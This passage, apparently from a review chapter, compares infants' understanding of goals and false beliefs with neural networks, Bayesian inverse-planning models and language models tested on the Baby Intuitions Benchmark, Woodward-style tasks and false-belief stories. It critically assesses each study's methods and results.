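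Moll and her co-authors distinguish anticipating from predicting. A child can get ready for someone's next move without being able to say what it will be, as a player gets ready for a ball in flight without being able to say where it will land. In an experiment by Wendy Garnham and Josef Perner, children had to put down a mat quickly to soften a character's landing at the bottom of one of two slides. If the character hadn't seen its ball being moved, three-year-olds put the mat by the slide that led to where the character had left the ball. Children of about that age also bite their lips or grip their chairs as a character approaches a box that doesn't contain what the character expects.

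On this account, toddlers should do better when they can take part than when they only watch, but the evidence so far suggests the opposite. The 2019 meta-analysis found its best evidence of success in looking-time tasks, and Southgate's experiment with swapped objects has failed to replicate. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on findings that may not hold up. It is also unclear how practical understanding differs from keeping track of what someone has missed. If a toddler can warn a woman without realizing that she is wrong, Powell and colleagues could say the toddler has noticed her ignorance.

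### Evidence from the brain

Brain measurements might show whether infants and adults use the same processes to track beliefs. In 2018, Daniel Hyde and colleagues used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brains of seven-month-olds as they watched someone search for a hidden object. Activity near the temporoparietal junction, a region adults use when they think about beliefs, was higher when the person's belief was false than when it was true. This fits early belief understanding, but the region also responds when attention shifts unexpectedly, and true-belief and false-belief scenes differ in when the person looks away and comes back. The crane and adult button-press experiments show that such differences can strongly affect results.

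Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2020 with three- and four-year-olds. They compared the thickness and surface area of the children's cortex with their scores on spoken and non-verbal tasks. Success on the spoken tasks correlated with the structure of the temporoparietal junction and the precuneus, while success on the non-verbal tasks correlated with the structure of a separate network that included the supramarginal gyrus. The researchers took this as evidence for two systems. But if children's glances mostly follow the object's last hiding place, as they seemed to in Kaltefleiter's study, the two networks could just as well reflect two kinds of task. Correlations with brain structure in preschoolers also can't show what infants do.

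### One experiment, seven predictions

An experiment with false information could separate most of these accounts. A woman has found her toy in a red box and in a blue box equally often. An 18-month-old watches her put it in the red box and leave. A second person pockets the toy, puts something disgusting in each box and says, "The toy is in the blue box." In one version, the woman returns just in time to hear this, so she should think the toy is in the blue box. In the other, she returns afterwards and should still think it is in the red box. Some infants watch her reach into a box, and others get a chance to warn her first. The colours swap roles across infants.

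The predictions for the two-systems account assume that only seeing an object creates a registration. On Heyes's account, the sentence makes infants picture the toy in the blue box whoever hears it, so a reach to the red box is always more novel than a reach to the blue one. The experiment would not distinguish the two-systems account from the search rule, because their predictions differ only when someone mistakes one object for another.

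| Account | Longer look, she heard | Longer look, she did not hear | Warning, she heard | Warning, she did not hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early belief understanding | Reach to red | Reach to blue | Blue box | Red box |
| Knowledge before belief | No difference | No difference | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Two systems | Reach to blue | Reach to blue | Red box | Red box |
| Search rule | Reach to blue | Reach to blue | Red box | Red box |
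| Novelty and forgetting | Reach to red | Reach to red | No prediction | No prediction |
| Altercentric bias (faded by 18 months) | No difference | No difference | No prediction | No prediction |
| Understanding through interaction | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Blue box | Red box |

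## Infants and neural networks tested on the same videos

Most experiments on infants' understanding of goals use their own displays, from live hands to jumping circles. When infants pass one test and fail another, the difference may therefore come from a puppet's eyes or the speed of a film rather than from how well they understand goals. These displays also don't suit machine-learning models, which often need thousands of examples. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) tried to solve both problems in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* with animated tasks that infants can watch and a computer can generate in any number.

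### Six tasks in one grid world

Each video shows a small grid world from above. The agents and objects are plain coloured shapes without eyes or limbs. Infants watch eight familiarisation videos in which an agent behaves consistently, and then two test videos. As in other violation-of-expectation studies, the test video that should surprise them looks more like the familiarisation videos than the other test video does.

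*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested 58 eleven-month-olds on the tasks over video calls. There were 288 usable sessions, and 32 infants completed all six tasks. Each test video froze at the end, and the trial lasted until the infant had looked away for two seconds. The p value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference in looking time at least as large as the one observed.

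| Task | Familiarisation videos | Test video meant to be unexpected | Test video meant to be expected | Infants | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Agent goes to one of two objects, always in about the same place | Objects swap, and it goes to the other object in the old place | It goes to the same object in its new place | 48 | .049 |
| Multi-agent | Agent chooses the same object in varying places | The same agent goes to the other object | A new agent goes to the other object | 49 | .071 (reversed) |
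| Inaccessible goal | Agent chooses the same object in varying places | It goes to the other object, though both are within reach | It goes to the other object because walls enclose the usual one | 47 | .891 |
| Efficient agent | Agent goes around an obstacle to an object | It repeats the detour when the obstacle has gone or moved | It takes an efficient path | 47 | .008 |
| Inefficient agent | Agent makes the same detours with nothing in the way | It makes a needless detour | It takes an efficient path | 49 | .119 |
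| Instrumental action | Agent fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object | It fetches the key when it doesn't need to | It goes straight to the object | 48 | .853 |

Infants showed the expected pattern in the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks, but no reliable difference in the other four. The goal-directed result is weak by itself because it only just reached significance and was one of six tests. But an earlier experiment with 24 infants produced the same result (p = .040), and chance would produce two results this strong in the same direction only about 1 time in 1,000. However, as in Woodward's design, infants may simply prefer the old path.

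The other four results are weak evidence that infants lack the expectations tested. The reported statistics imply an effect of about 0.41 standard deviations in the efficient-agent task and about 0.29 in the goal-directed task, the latter matching Kunin and colleagues' average for looking-time studies. A study with 48 infants would miss an effect of 0.29 about half the time. Some of the expectations also came from studies of older infants. For example, the idea that an agent will choose an object it can reach over one it can't came partly from research with 16-month-olds.

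Stojnić and colleagues suggested other reasons for the failures. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the video meant to show the expected outcome, so infants may have looked longer at it because the agent was new. Earlier studies had avoided this problem by showing the new person in both test events. In the inaccessible-goal task, the obstacles had moved by the time of the test, and infants may have thought the agent was in a different place, where its old goal no longer applied. The infants also had no experience with the key, whereas earlier studies of tool use had relied on familiar actions, such as pulling a cloth to get a toy, or had let infants try the tool first. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results.

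### Three networks and a score of zero

The same paper tested three neural networks on the infants' videos. All three follow the design of ToMnet, a network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues published in 2018. Each condenses the familiarisation videos into a set of numbers that describes the agent, then combines these with the current frame of the test video to predict what happens next. Two networks, BC-MLP and BC-RNN, predict the agent's next movement, a method called behavioural cloning. BC-MLP processes each moment of the familiarisation videos separately, while BC-RNN processes them in order. The third network, the video model, predicts the whole next frame.

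BIB has 28,000 training episodes of nine videos each, and Gandhi and colleagues used 80% of them for training. In some, an agent goes to the only object in view. In others, the agent chooses between two objects right beside it, is replaced partway through by another agent, or uses a key to escape from behind a barrier. The agents never do anything unexpected. To pass the goal-directed task, a network has to combine what it learned about navigating the grid with what it learned about consistent choices, because no training episode includes both.

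For networks, the researchers measured surprise by prediction error instead of looking time. They compared each prediction with what happened next and used the largest error in the video. In the full benchmark, a network is correct if this error is larger for the unexpected video than for the expected one. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

BC-MLP scored only 26% on the goal-directed task because it had learned where the agent went rather than which object the agent chose. Woodward designed her experiment to detect this confusion. The other two networks scored about 48%, and in roughly 70% of trials they predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. All three predicted efficient paths very well, but BC-RNN and the video model predicted them just as much for an agent that had been wandering about. In the task with the key, the networks mostly predicted that the agent would go straight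 to the object, which was right only when no barrier blocked the way.

Stojnić and colleagues put infants' looking times and networks' prediction errors on a common scale, where 0 means that the two test videos were equally surprising. They then calculated the typical gap between the infants' and each network's scores for the unexpected video across the six tasks. The gap was 0.297 for the video model, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. It was only 0.143 for a hypothetical model that scored 0 on every task.

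The measure itself explains much of this result. Looking times vary so much from infant to infant that the group's average score stays close to 0 even in tasks where infants show the expected pattern. The networks' errors vary less, so their average scores can be much further from 0. Suppose infants average 0.2 on a task and a network scores 0.7. The network correctly identifies the surprising video, but its score is 0.5 away from the infants', while a score of 0 would be only 0.2 away. A model that clearly separated the two videos in the intended direction on every task would score about 1 each time. It would pass the whole benchmark, but its overall gap from the infants would be at least 0.86, which is larger than that of any of the three networks.

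#### "Infants outperform AI"

In the goal-directed task, infants expected the agent to stick to its object, and the networks didn't. In the efficient-agent task, the networks showed the expected pattern more strongly than the infants did. The news headlines *Infants outperform AI when it comes to detecting the motivations of others* (Lucas, 2023) and *Infants Outperform AI in "Commonsense Psychology"* (Neuroscience News) fairly describe the first result but not the second.

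The inefficient-agent task is harder to judge because infants did not look reliably longer at a needless detour. Stojnić and colleagues say that infants, unlike the networks, expected even a wasteful agent to become efficient in a new setting. Their claim depends on finding no significant difference between this task and the efficient-agent task (p = .484), which doesn't show that infants responded to both in the same way.

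In the other three tasks, infants showed no reliable expectations, and the researchers attributed the networks' apparent successes to shortcuts. For example, the video model's surprise score was higher when an agent abandoned an object it could reach, but the model may have learned only that agents go to whatever they can reach. The researchers' explanation is probably right, but they can look for such shortcuts by testing a network on thousands more videos, which they can't do with a baby.

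Infants would do worse than the headlines suggest if we scored them as we score the networks, by counting how many looked longer at the unexpected video. If the differences between infants follow a bell curve, the effects above correspond to about 61% correct in the goal-directed task and 66% in the efficient-agent task. The "AI" in the headlines was also very small, with fewer than a million adjustable parameters in each of the two behavioural-cloning networks.

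### Later models on the same tasks

By the time those headlines appeared, another kind of model had nearly solved the benchmark. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used inverse planning, which infers an agent's goal from its actions. Their model also learns how strongly each agent prefers each object and how efficiently it moves, and carries these estimates over from one video to the next.

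The model starts by treating an agent as equally likely to choose either of two objects. It then updates the probabilities by counting the agent's choices, plus one imaginary choice of each object. If the agent has chosen the blue object all eight times, the probability that it will choose blue again is (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 90%. For a new agent, the probability goes back to 50%. If walls enclose the blue object, the model removes it from the options and predicts that the agent will go to the other one. If an agent keeps making pointless detours, the model lowers β, which controls how reliably the agent takes the best action, and so gives another detour a higher probability.

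This model got almost every comparison right, but it received the positions and identities of the shapes directly, without having to find them in a picture. The researchers also built in the assumptions that agents have preferences and plan routes. To turn the model's inferences into plausibility judgements, they tuned it on 220 synthetic episodes that included implausible behaviour, which BIB's training set leaves out. The result shows that these assumptions are enough to pass the benchmark, but not how an infant or a network could learn them.

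Tianmin Shu and colleagues had reached a similar result on AGENT, another 2021 benchmark, with BIPaCK, a model that combines inverse planning with simulated physics. AGENT also tests whether a model expects agents to have particular objects as goals and to move efficiently, but Shu's team compared models with adults, not infants. AGENT has no tasks with several agents, and its training and test videos are more alike than BIB's. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) wanted to use AGENT too in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, but they found no published code, could not reproduce the results, and knew of no other paper that had tested a model on it.

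Other researchers tried to do better on BIB with networks that learn. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) trains a video transformer, which uses only the pictures and learns which parts of earlier frames matter for the current one. Bortoletto and colleagues gave their network, IRENE, a description of each frame that lists the shapes and their arrangement. The table gives the percentage of video pairs that each model got right. In the inefficient-agent row, both videos show a needless detour, and a model is correct if its surprise score is higher when the agent had been efficient before.

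| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video model | Bayesian model | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 26 | 48 | 48 | 100 | 81 | 49 |
| Multi-agent | 49 | 48 | 50 | 99 | 49 | 75 |
| Inaccessible goal | 77 | 82 | 74 | 100 | 86 | 86 |
| Efficient agent, old path repeated | 94 | 93 | 99 | 95 | 98 | 98 |
| Inefficient agent | 74 | 57 | 50 | 97 | 34 | 86 |
| Key, no barrier | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 78 |
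| Key, blocking barrier | 47 | 57 | 63 | 100 | 64 | 84 |

The video transformer was the first of these learned networks to do well on the goal-directed task, but Hein and Diepold found that it often relied on quirks of its training. It did almost as well with one familiarisation video as with eight, and it usually based its prediction on the agent's first or last step. In the task with the key, it predicted in 47% of cases that the agent would begin by moving to the key's position, even when the key was far away, probably because the key had always been next to the agent in training. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish even when no agent had used the key.

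Bortoletto and colleagues conclude from the multi-agent task that IRENE can link preferences to particular agents. But IRENE was at chance on the goal-directed task, so it is unclear what preferences it could be linking. Both multi-agent test videos show a move to the object that the first agent had passed over, made by that agent in one video and by an unfamiliar agent in the other. A network could pass just by making smaller errors when an unfamiliar agent appears. When the researchers gave IRENE information only about shapes next to each other, its multi-agent score rose to 98% while its score for efficient paths fell to 32%, which makes a general understanding of agents even less likely.

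A high score on BIB also doesn't show that a model thinks like an infant. The benchmark takes its correct answers from earlier studies, and the responses of infants who watched these videos clearly matched only two of them. The video transformer's 34% on inefficient agents counts as a failure, but Hein and Diepold point out that it is closer to what infants did, since infants did not clearly distinguish agents that had been efficient from agents that had not.

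The same problem affects *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024), which adds eight tasks, several of which involve interactions between agents. A transformer that learned from unlabelled videos did better on BIB than earlier learned models but did poorly on the new tasks. Evidence that infants attribute beliefs is much weaker than evidence that they attribute goals, so if a model failed a belief task, it would be hard to say whether it lacked something that infants have.

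### Vision-language models and the two toys

Vision-language models learn from huge numbers of images and texts and can answer questions about pictures, so researchers can test them on a task without training them for it. Treger and Ullman (2025) tested models this way on a version of Woodward's experiment in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding in AI Models*, and a 2026 revision reports results for eight models.

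In 100 videos, an animate actor, such as a girl or a dog, goes to one of two objects. In another 100, a pendulum knocks an inanimate actor, such as a ball, towards one of the objects. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses which of two pictures shows what happens next. Treger and Ullman counted an answer as correct if it showed the girl going to the same object as before, in its new place, or the ball going to the same place as before. They tested 100 adults in each condition, and each person watched one video. The models received up to ten still frames from each video and written instructions.

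The last column of the table shows how many percentage points more often a viewer chose the old place for inanimate actors than for animate ones, so it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. A viewer who ignored the difference between a girl and a ball would score about 0.

| Viewer | Released | Animate actors, correct | Inanimate actors, correct | Extra choices of the old place for inanimate actors |
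|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | – | 75% | 81% | 56 |
| Qwen VL Max | 2024 | 48% | 49% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 35% | 60% | −5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 84% | 58% | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 2026 | 41% | 47% | −12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 63% | 90% | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 37% | 94% | 31 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2026 | 85% | 88% | 73 |

Treger and Ullman stress that the models correctly identified whether an actor was animate 98% of the time, but that most of them did not use this to predict what the actor would do. This holds for the 2024 models and Gemini 3.1 Flash, but the other four clearly made different predictions for animate and inanimate actors. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus did not differ significantly from adults in either condition. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 37% of the animate videos right because it favoured the old place in general,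 though much more for balls than for girls.

Treger and Ullman also trained smaller networks to see whether information about which actors are animate helps a network learn. With 320 training sequences, a network given each actor's label, "animate" or "inanimate", soon made perfect predictions, while one without labels reached about 80% accuracy. The labels revealed most of the rule, since animate actors always followed the object and inanimate ones never did. In a more informative version, a network first learned to tell the two apart by whether an actor moved by itself, then learned to predict where actors would go. Its predictions were nearly perfect with a small set of examples, whereas a network that learned everything at once reached only 85% with the largest set.

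Nobody seems to have published results for late-2026 models on BIB or a Woodward-type task. Studies from that year show mixed results on related abilities. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine models on animated triangles whose movements suggest intentions to most adults. The models attributed less intention to the triangles than typical adults do, but were close to them on animations of simple goal-directed or random movement. In a separate task about what another person can see, the models answered from their own viewpoint on 78% of trials when they did not reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning helped several of them.

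Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, asked 25 models about things that images and videos imply but don't show, such as why someone stops running after a bus. The best model, GPT-6-astra, answered 53.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.1% for people. On social questions, the figures were 46.1% and 89.1%. Across all models, about half of the mistakes were visual, such as missing an important detail or confusing one person with another. A wrong answer about someone's motive therefore doesn't always mean a model can't reason about motives.

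### How fair are the comparisons?

The BIB networks learned from about 200,000 videos of shapes moving around a grid, while each infant saw eight before a test. But an eleven-month-old has watched people and objects for nearly a year, and the networks had learned almost nothing outside the benchmark. Gandhi and colleagues described the training videos as a generous substitute for the brief familiarisation that infants get in a laboratory, and noted that nobody knew whether infants would also benefit from extra training of this kind. The comparison shows that the networks did not learn from these videos to expect object goals, but it can't show how much an infant would need to see to learn the same thing.

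Prediction error is also a doubtful substitute for looking time. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind a similar measure for physical events, that a model which has captured the principles at work will make smaller errors on plausible videos than on implausible ones. Even if that is true, a larger error doesn't necessarily reflect a broken principle, because the error in predicting a whole frame depends partly on how much of the picture changes. The result can also depend on how researchers combine the errors. Gandhi and colleagues used the largest error in each video because averages gave worse scores, whereas Hein and Diepold's transformer did better on most tasks with averages.

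Looking time has different problems, because it also depends on boredom, tiredness and a liking for new things. In the multi-agent task, a new agent could make an infant look longer and increase a network's error for quite different reasons. So if infants and a network both respond more to the same video, this is only weak evidence that they share an expectation, and a difference between them is just as hard to interpret.

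Instructions also matter when testing vision-language models. Treger and Ullman told their models to predict what would happen next, which nobody can tell an infant to do. They compare the models with the infants in the 1998 study, who they say were right about 75% of the time, but those infants were reacting to a reach that had already happened. The evidence that infants predict a reach before it happens is weaker. The adults in Treger and Ullman's study are a better comparison because they answered the same question about the same videos.

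Turning an infant experiment into a story changes it even more. In *BabyReasoningBench*, Dhole (2026) rewrote 19 classic tasks for infants and children as multiple-choice questions and says that most are trivial for leading models in this form. Even a small language model trained on 100 million words of child-directed text correctly answered 10 of 11 questions describing a test like Onishi and Baillargeon's. But the questions state what an infant has to work out from watching, including who saw the toy move.

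## What the infant findings imply for machines that infer intent

A home robot that sees someone carry a plate to a table has to infer her goal before it can help. Researchers who build such systems often cite infants as a model, and the infant experiments suggest five design choices. The evidence behind these choices ranges from fairly good to very weak, but a choice may suit a machine even if infants work differently.

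### Five design choices

Woodward's infants looked longer when a hand went to a new toy than when it took a new path. A machine built on this finding would store "wants the bear" separately from "moves left", so that when the bear moves, the machine predicts a reach to the bear's new position. Many laboratories have found the infant effect, but it is small on average, and a preference for the old path could explain some of it. The machine should also allow for goals that aren't objects. A jogger may not be heading for any object, and three-month-olds who saw a hand reach for different toys in one place expected it to return to that place. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers which of 24 destinations a simulated pedestrian is walking to, but can't discover a goal that isn't on its list.

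The assumption that agents are roughly efficient has the best support. In several laboratories, infants looked longer at needless detours, and the finding held up in a preregistered replication with three-month-olds, though some of these infants may only have noticed that a familiar obstacle was missing. Doering and colleagues assume that pedestrians take nearly the shortest path, with some random variation, because an observer can infer little about a walker's destination if the walker might take any route. The objection to this assumption is that people waste effort in systematic ways, which random variation doesn't describe.

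A machine can also judge how much someone wants a thing by what she gives up for it. Ten-month-olds seemed to do this in three experiments with barriers, ramps and gaps, but one team ran all three, and infants of the same age did not expect an agent to choose the easier of two ways to get a banana. It can also be hard to tell how big a sacrifice is for the agent. Someone with little money may want a medicine badly and still refuse to pay much for it, so a machine that ignored her budget would wrongly infer that she hardly wanted it.

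A machine could sort the things it sees into agents and objects before inferring any goals. Infants respond to faces, replies, self-propelled movement and varied routes, but no single cue seems necessary. Biro and colleagues also doubt that infants need to classify a thing before attributing a goal to it. A strict filter would make the machine ignore an unfamiliar robot that was pursuing a goal. The machine could instead compare how well a goal and a simple physical cause, such as a push, each explain the movement, and leave the question open when they explain it equally well.

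Infant research gives the weakest support for modelling an agent's beliefs separately from the facts, since several of the main false-belief experiments have failed to replicate, but the engineering case for doing so doesn't depend on those experiments. When Baker and colleagues made their model assume that agents always know the truth, its inferences no longer correlated at all with adults' judgements of what an agent believed. Doering and colleagues give each pedestrian a separate list of which places she thinks are open. If an engineer marks a café as closed on that list, the predicted chance that she will go there falls, though not in a simple way. But almost any detour makes sense if the walker can believe anything. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) limits this freedom by requiring an agent's beliefs to be consistent with what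 it has seen.

### When two goals explain the same behaviour

Even a perfect record of what someone does can't show both what she wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that any set of goals fits any behaviour if we are free to choose how the person turns goals into actions.

Suppose a woman takes tea rather than coffee 88% of the time. In the choice rule used earlier for inverse planning, β sets how reliably an agent picks the better option. A negative β describes an agent that tends to pick the worse one.

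| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | Predicted chance of tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and chooses sensibly | 2 | 0 | β = 1 | 88% |
| She dislikes tea and tends to choose badly | −2 | 0 | β = −1 | 88% |
| She doesn't care and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea 88% of the time | 88% |

The first two rows make the same predictions because the rule multiplies β by utility, and two minus signs cancel. Watching her choose more drinks would not show which row is right, and the answer makes no difference to predicting her next drink. It does matter for a machine meant to bring her a drink, which should bring tea if the first row is right and coffee if the second is.

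Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program. Some of the shortest explanations are absurd, such as that a person values exactly whatever she happens to do. They conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic account would have to be much longer because it must specify her biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The problem of the reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

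An efficiency assumption solves the tea problem by ruling out the alternatives in advance. If β must be positive, the second row is impossible, and if people act for reasons, the third is unlikely. But the same assumption misleads when someone keeps making the same mistake. A driver might take the long way home every day because she doesn't know that a shortcut has reopened. Suppose a machine compares two explanations: she enjoys the long road, which makes it worth 1 more to her than the shortcut, or she wants to get home quickly, which makes it worth 1 less. With β at 1, each trip is about 2.7 times as probable if she enjoys the road. After ten trips the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong explanation, and they grow with each further trip.

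If the machine also accounted for what she believes about the shortcut, it could avoid this error. It would still go wrong if she knew about the shortcut and took the old road out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't learn these from behaviour alone.

### Built in or learned

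People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. This seems to support Elizabeth Spelke's view that infants are born with a few basic systems of knowledge, one of which concerns agents and their goals. But infants also have wants of their own and feel what it is like to reach for things, so they might learn from their own experience how goals lead to actions, then apply this to others. They would still need a built-in assumption that other people are like them, but that is much less than a built-in system of knowledge about agents.

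Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that machines should have something like an infant's early understanding of objects and agents. Their main concern was that the systems of the time lacked it, and they left open whether designers should build it in or machines should learn it. Results on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) seemed to favour building it in, since a model with built-in preferences and planning solved almost every task, while networks that learned from videos did not. But some vision-language models of 2026, which had learned from enormous amounts of human text and images, made roughly the same predictions as adults on a version of Woodward's experiment.

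Models trained on text can also learn to represent beliefs without a component designed for that purpose. In a survey included in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Hieu Minh Nguyen describes experiments in which researchers read a character's beliefs from a language model's internal activity. Altering that activity significantly changed the model's answers to belief questions.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, show why "built in" and "learned" can be hard to separate. They train a small model to watch someone act and propose several possible goals, each with a probability. They don't give it the right answer, but reward it more when its proposals make the observed actions more likely, with a bonus for not settling on one explanation too soon. After training, it infers goals in a single step and does better than slower systems that carry out inverse planning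 each time. The model learns from behaviour, but the reward builds in the assumption that people act sensibly for their goals, because a planner calculates how likely each action is in the grid-world tasks, and a language model can do so in the household tasks.

These findings don't show whether infants learn their expectations or are born with them. A machine may need an assumption built in even if infants can learn it, or may learn it from billions of sentences even if infants have it at birth.

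### Language models on false-belief tests

According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), Michal Kosinski reported that the language model GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds. Because such stories are common online, he later had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new ones. On these, GPT-4, a stronger model, performed about as well as a six-year-old. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also describes Tomer Ullman's 2023 objection. In one classic story, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and a character who reads the label is misled. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had fooled her.

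Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o applies one theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions in the same way to different stories. This is a more demanding standard than giving correct answers. In one story, a man can take fruit from a box beside him or walk about 50 steps to a basket. In the other, he can see a film in 5 minutes or wait 90 minutes for another. He may like or dislike each kind of fruit or film, and may be wrong about what is on offer, so every version of the first story has a counterpart in the second.

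Within each story, GPT-4o's predictions matched a model of human reasoning better than they matched simpler alternatives, but its predictions agreed much less across the two stories.

| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the two stories |
|---|---|
| What he will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he wants | 0.18 |
| What he believes and wants together | 0.39 |

GPT-4o's answers were also inconsistent within a single story. The beliefs and desires it inferred from an action often did not lead it to predict that action. Muchovej and colleagues concluded that it had no single theory of mind. But they chose not to use human answers as the standard, so it is unclear how consistent people would be. Waiting 85 minutes is a different kind of burden from walking 50 steps, and a person might reasonably weigh them differently. The tests date from November 2024, and GPT-4o is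 now several generations old.

More recent studies find a similar gap between knowing what someone believes and using that knowledge. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the model was making a systematic mistake, perhaps by predicting what a fully informed person would do. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%, and brief extra training on related questions raised it to 69.7%. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a household task, a small Qwen model answered every question about supplied beliefs correctly but completed only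 20% of the matching tasks.

A model can also answer correctly because of how a question is worded. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 17 models 192 versions of a story in which someone moves an object. Larger models did better when the main character's belief was false but worse when it was true. Including the word "thinks" in the question also improved answers about false beliefs but worsened answers about true ones. Writers often use "she thinks" when she may be wrong, and the models had apparently learned to associate the phrase with mistaken beliefs.

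These three studies mostly used small models that anyone can download, so they provide little evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. According to Dhole, most text versions of infant tasks are trivial for leading models.

### Combining language models with inverse planning

Researchers used to write the possible goals and action probabilities for inverse planning by hand. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) instead had the language model GPT-4o propose 20 possible food preferences and estimate how someone with each one would act. They then used ordinary arithmetic to convert the estimates into probabilities.

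In one test, a person could see an open Chinese restaurant but walked on until she saw that a Japanese one was closed, then went back and ate Chinese food. She also passed up an open Mexican restaurant, so she probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined system gave this explanation a probability of 48.4%, while GPT-4o answering directly gave it 1.2%. If the Japanese restaurant was open and she still turned back, the combined system's probability fell to 0.3%.

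The system also answered questions about people searching for things in a flat. It got 67.5% right, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. But on questions where the person searching held a false belief, it scored 46.6%, hardly better than GPT-4's 42.7% and far below people's 76.7%.

Ying and colleagues go further by having a model translate pictures and instructions into a small formal world, in which a planner can work out what a sensible agent would do. They compared the results with people's judgements in two older experiments, the food-truck task and one in which an astronaut crosses different kinds of ground to collect packages. The middle column gives the results when a language model received the same formal world but had to draw the conclusions itself.

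| What people judged | Full system | Without the planner | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about food trucks | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Preferences for food | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Cost of crossing the ground | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |

The middle column suggests that the calculation matters more than the translation. But o3 did about as well as the full system on most of another set of puzzles, which involved keys and doors, and stronger models have appeared since. The full system also works only in grid worlds with clearly stated rules, where an agent's options are easy to list. A robot in a real kitchen isn't given a list of possible actions.

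### What passing an infant test would show

Passing a version of Onishi and Baillargeon's test would not by itself show that a machine understands false beliefs. Researchers still disagree about whether the 15-month-olds who pass it do. An infant or a machine could pass just by expecting people to search for an object where they last saw it. A machine may also have read thousands of similar stories, which no infant has, so equal scores don't show that the two share an ability.

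The evidence on goals is better, but the same caution applies. A program that only remembered which toy a hand had touched would pass Woodward's basic test. Psychologists take the infants' result more seriously because the effect usually disappeared when a rod or a limp hand touched the toy, or when there was only one toy. A machine would need the same controls, and new ones for shortcuts that infants can't take.

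Many infants would also fail the standard of consistency that Muchovej and colleagues applied to GPT-4o, since 18-month-olds who do well on one false-belief task often do badly on another. In their introduction to *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) note that scientists and engineers still disagree about what theory of mind is. At the workshop behind that volume, the psychologist Geoffrey Bird called for abandoning inadequate tests and argued that the core of the ability is generalising across contexts. A single task can't test that, whether it is a false-belief story given to a machine or a looking-time experiment with an infant.
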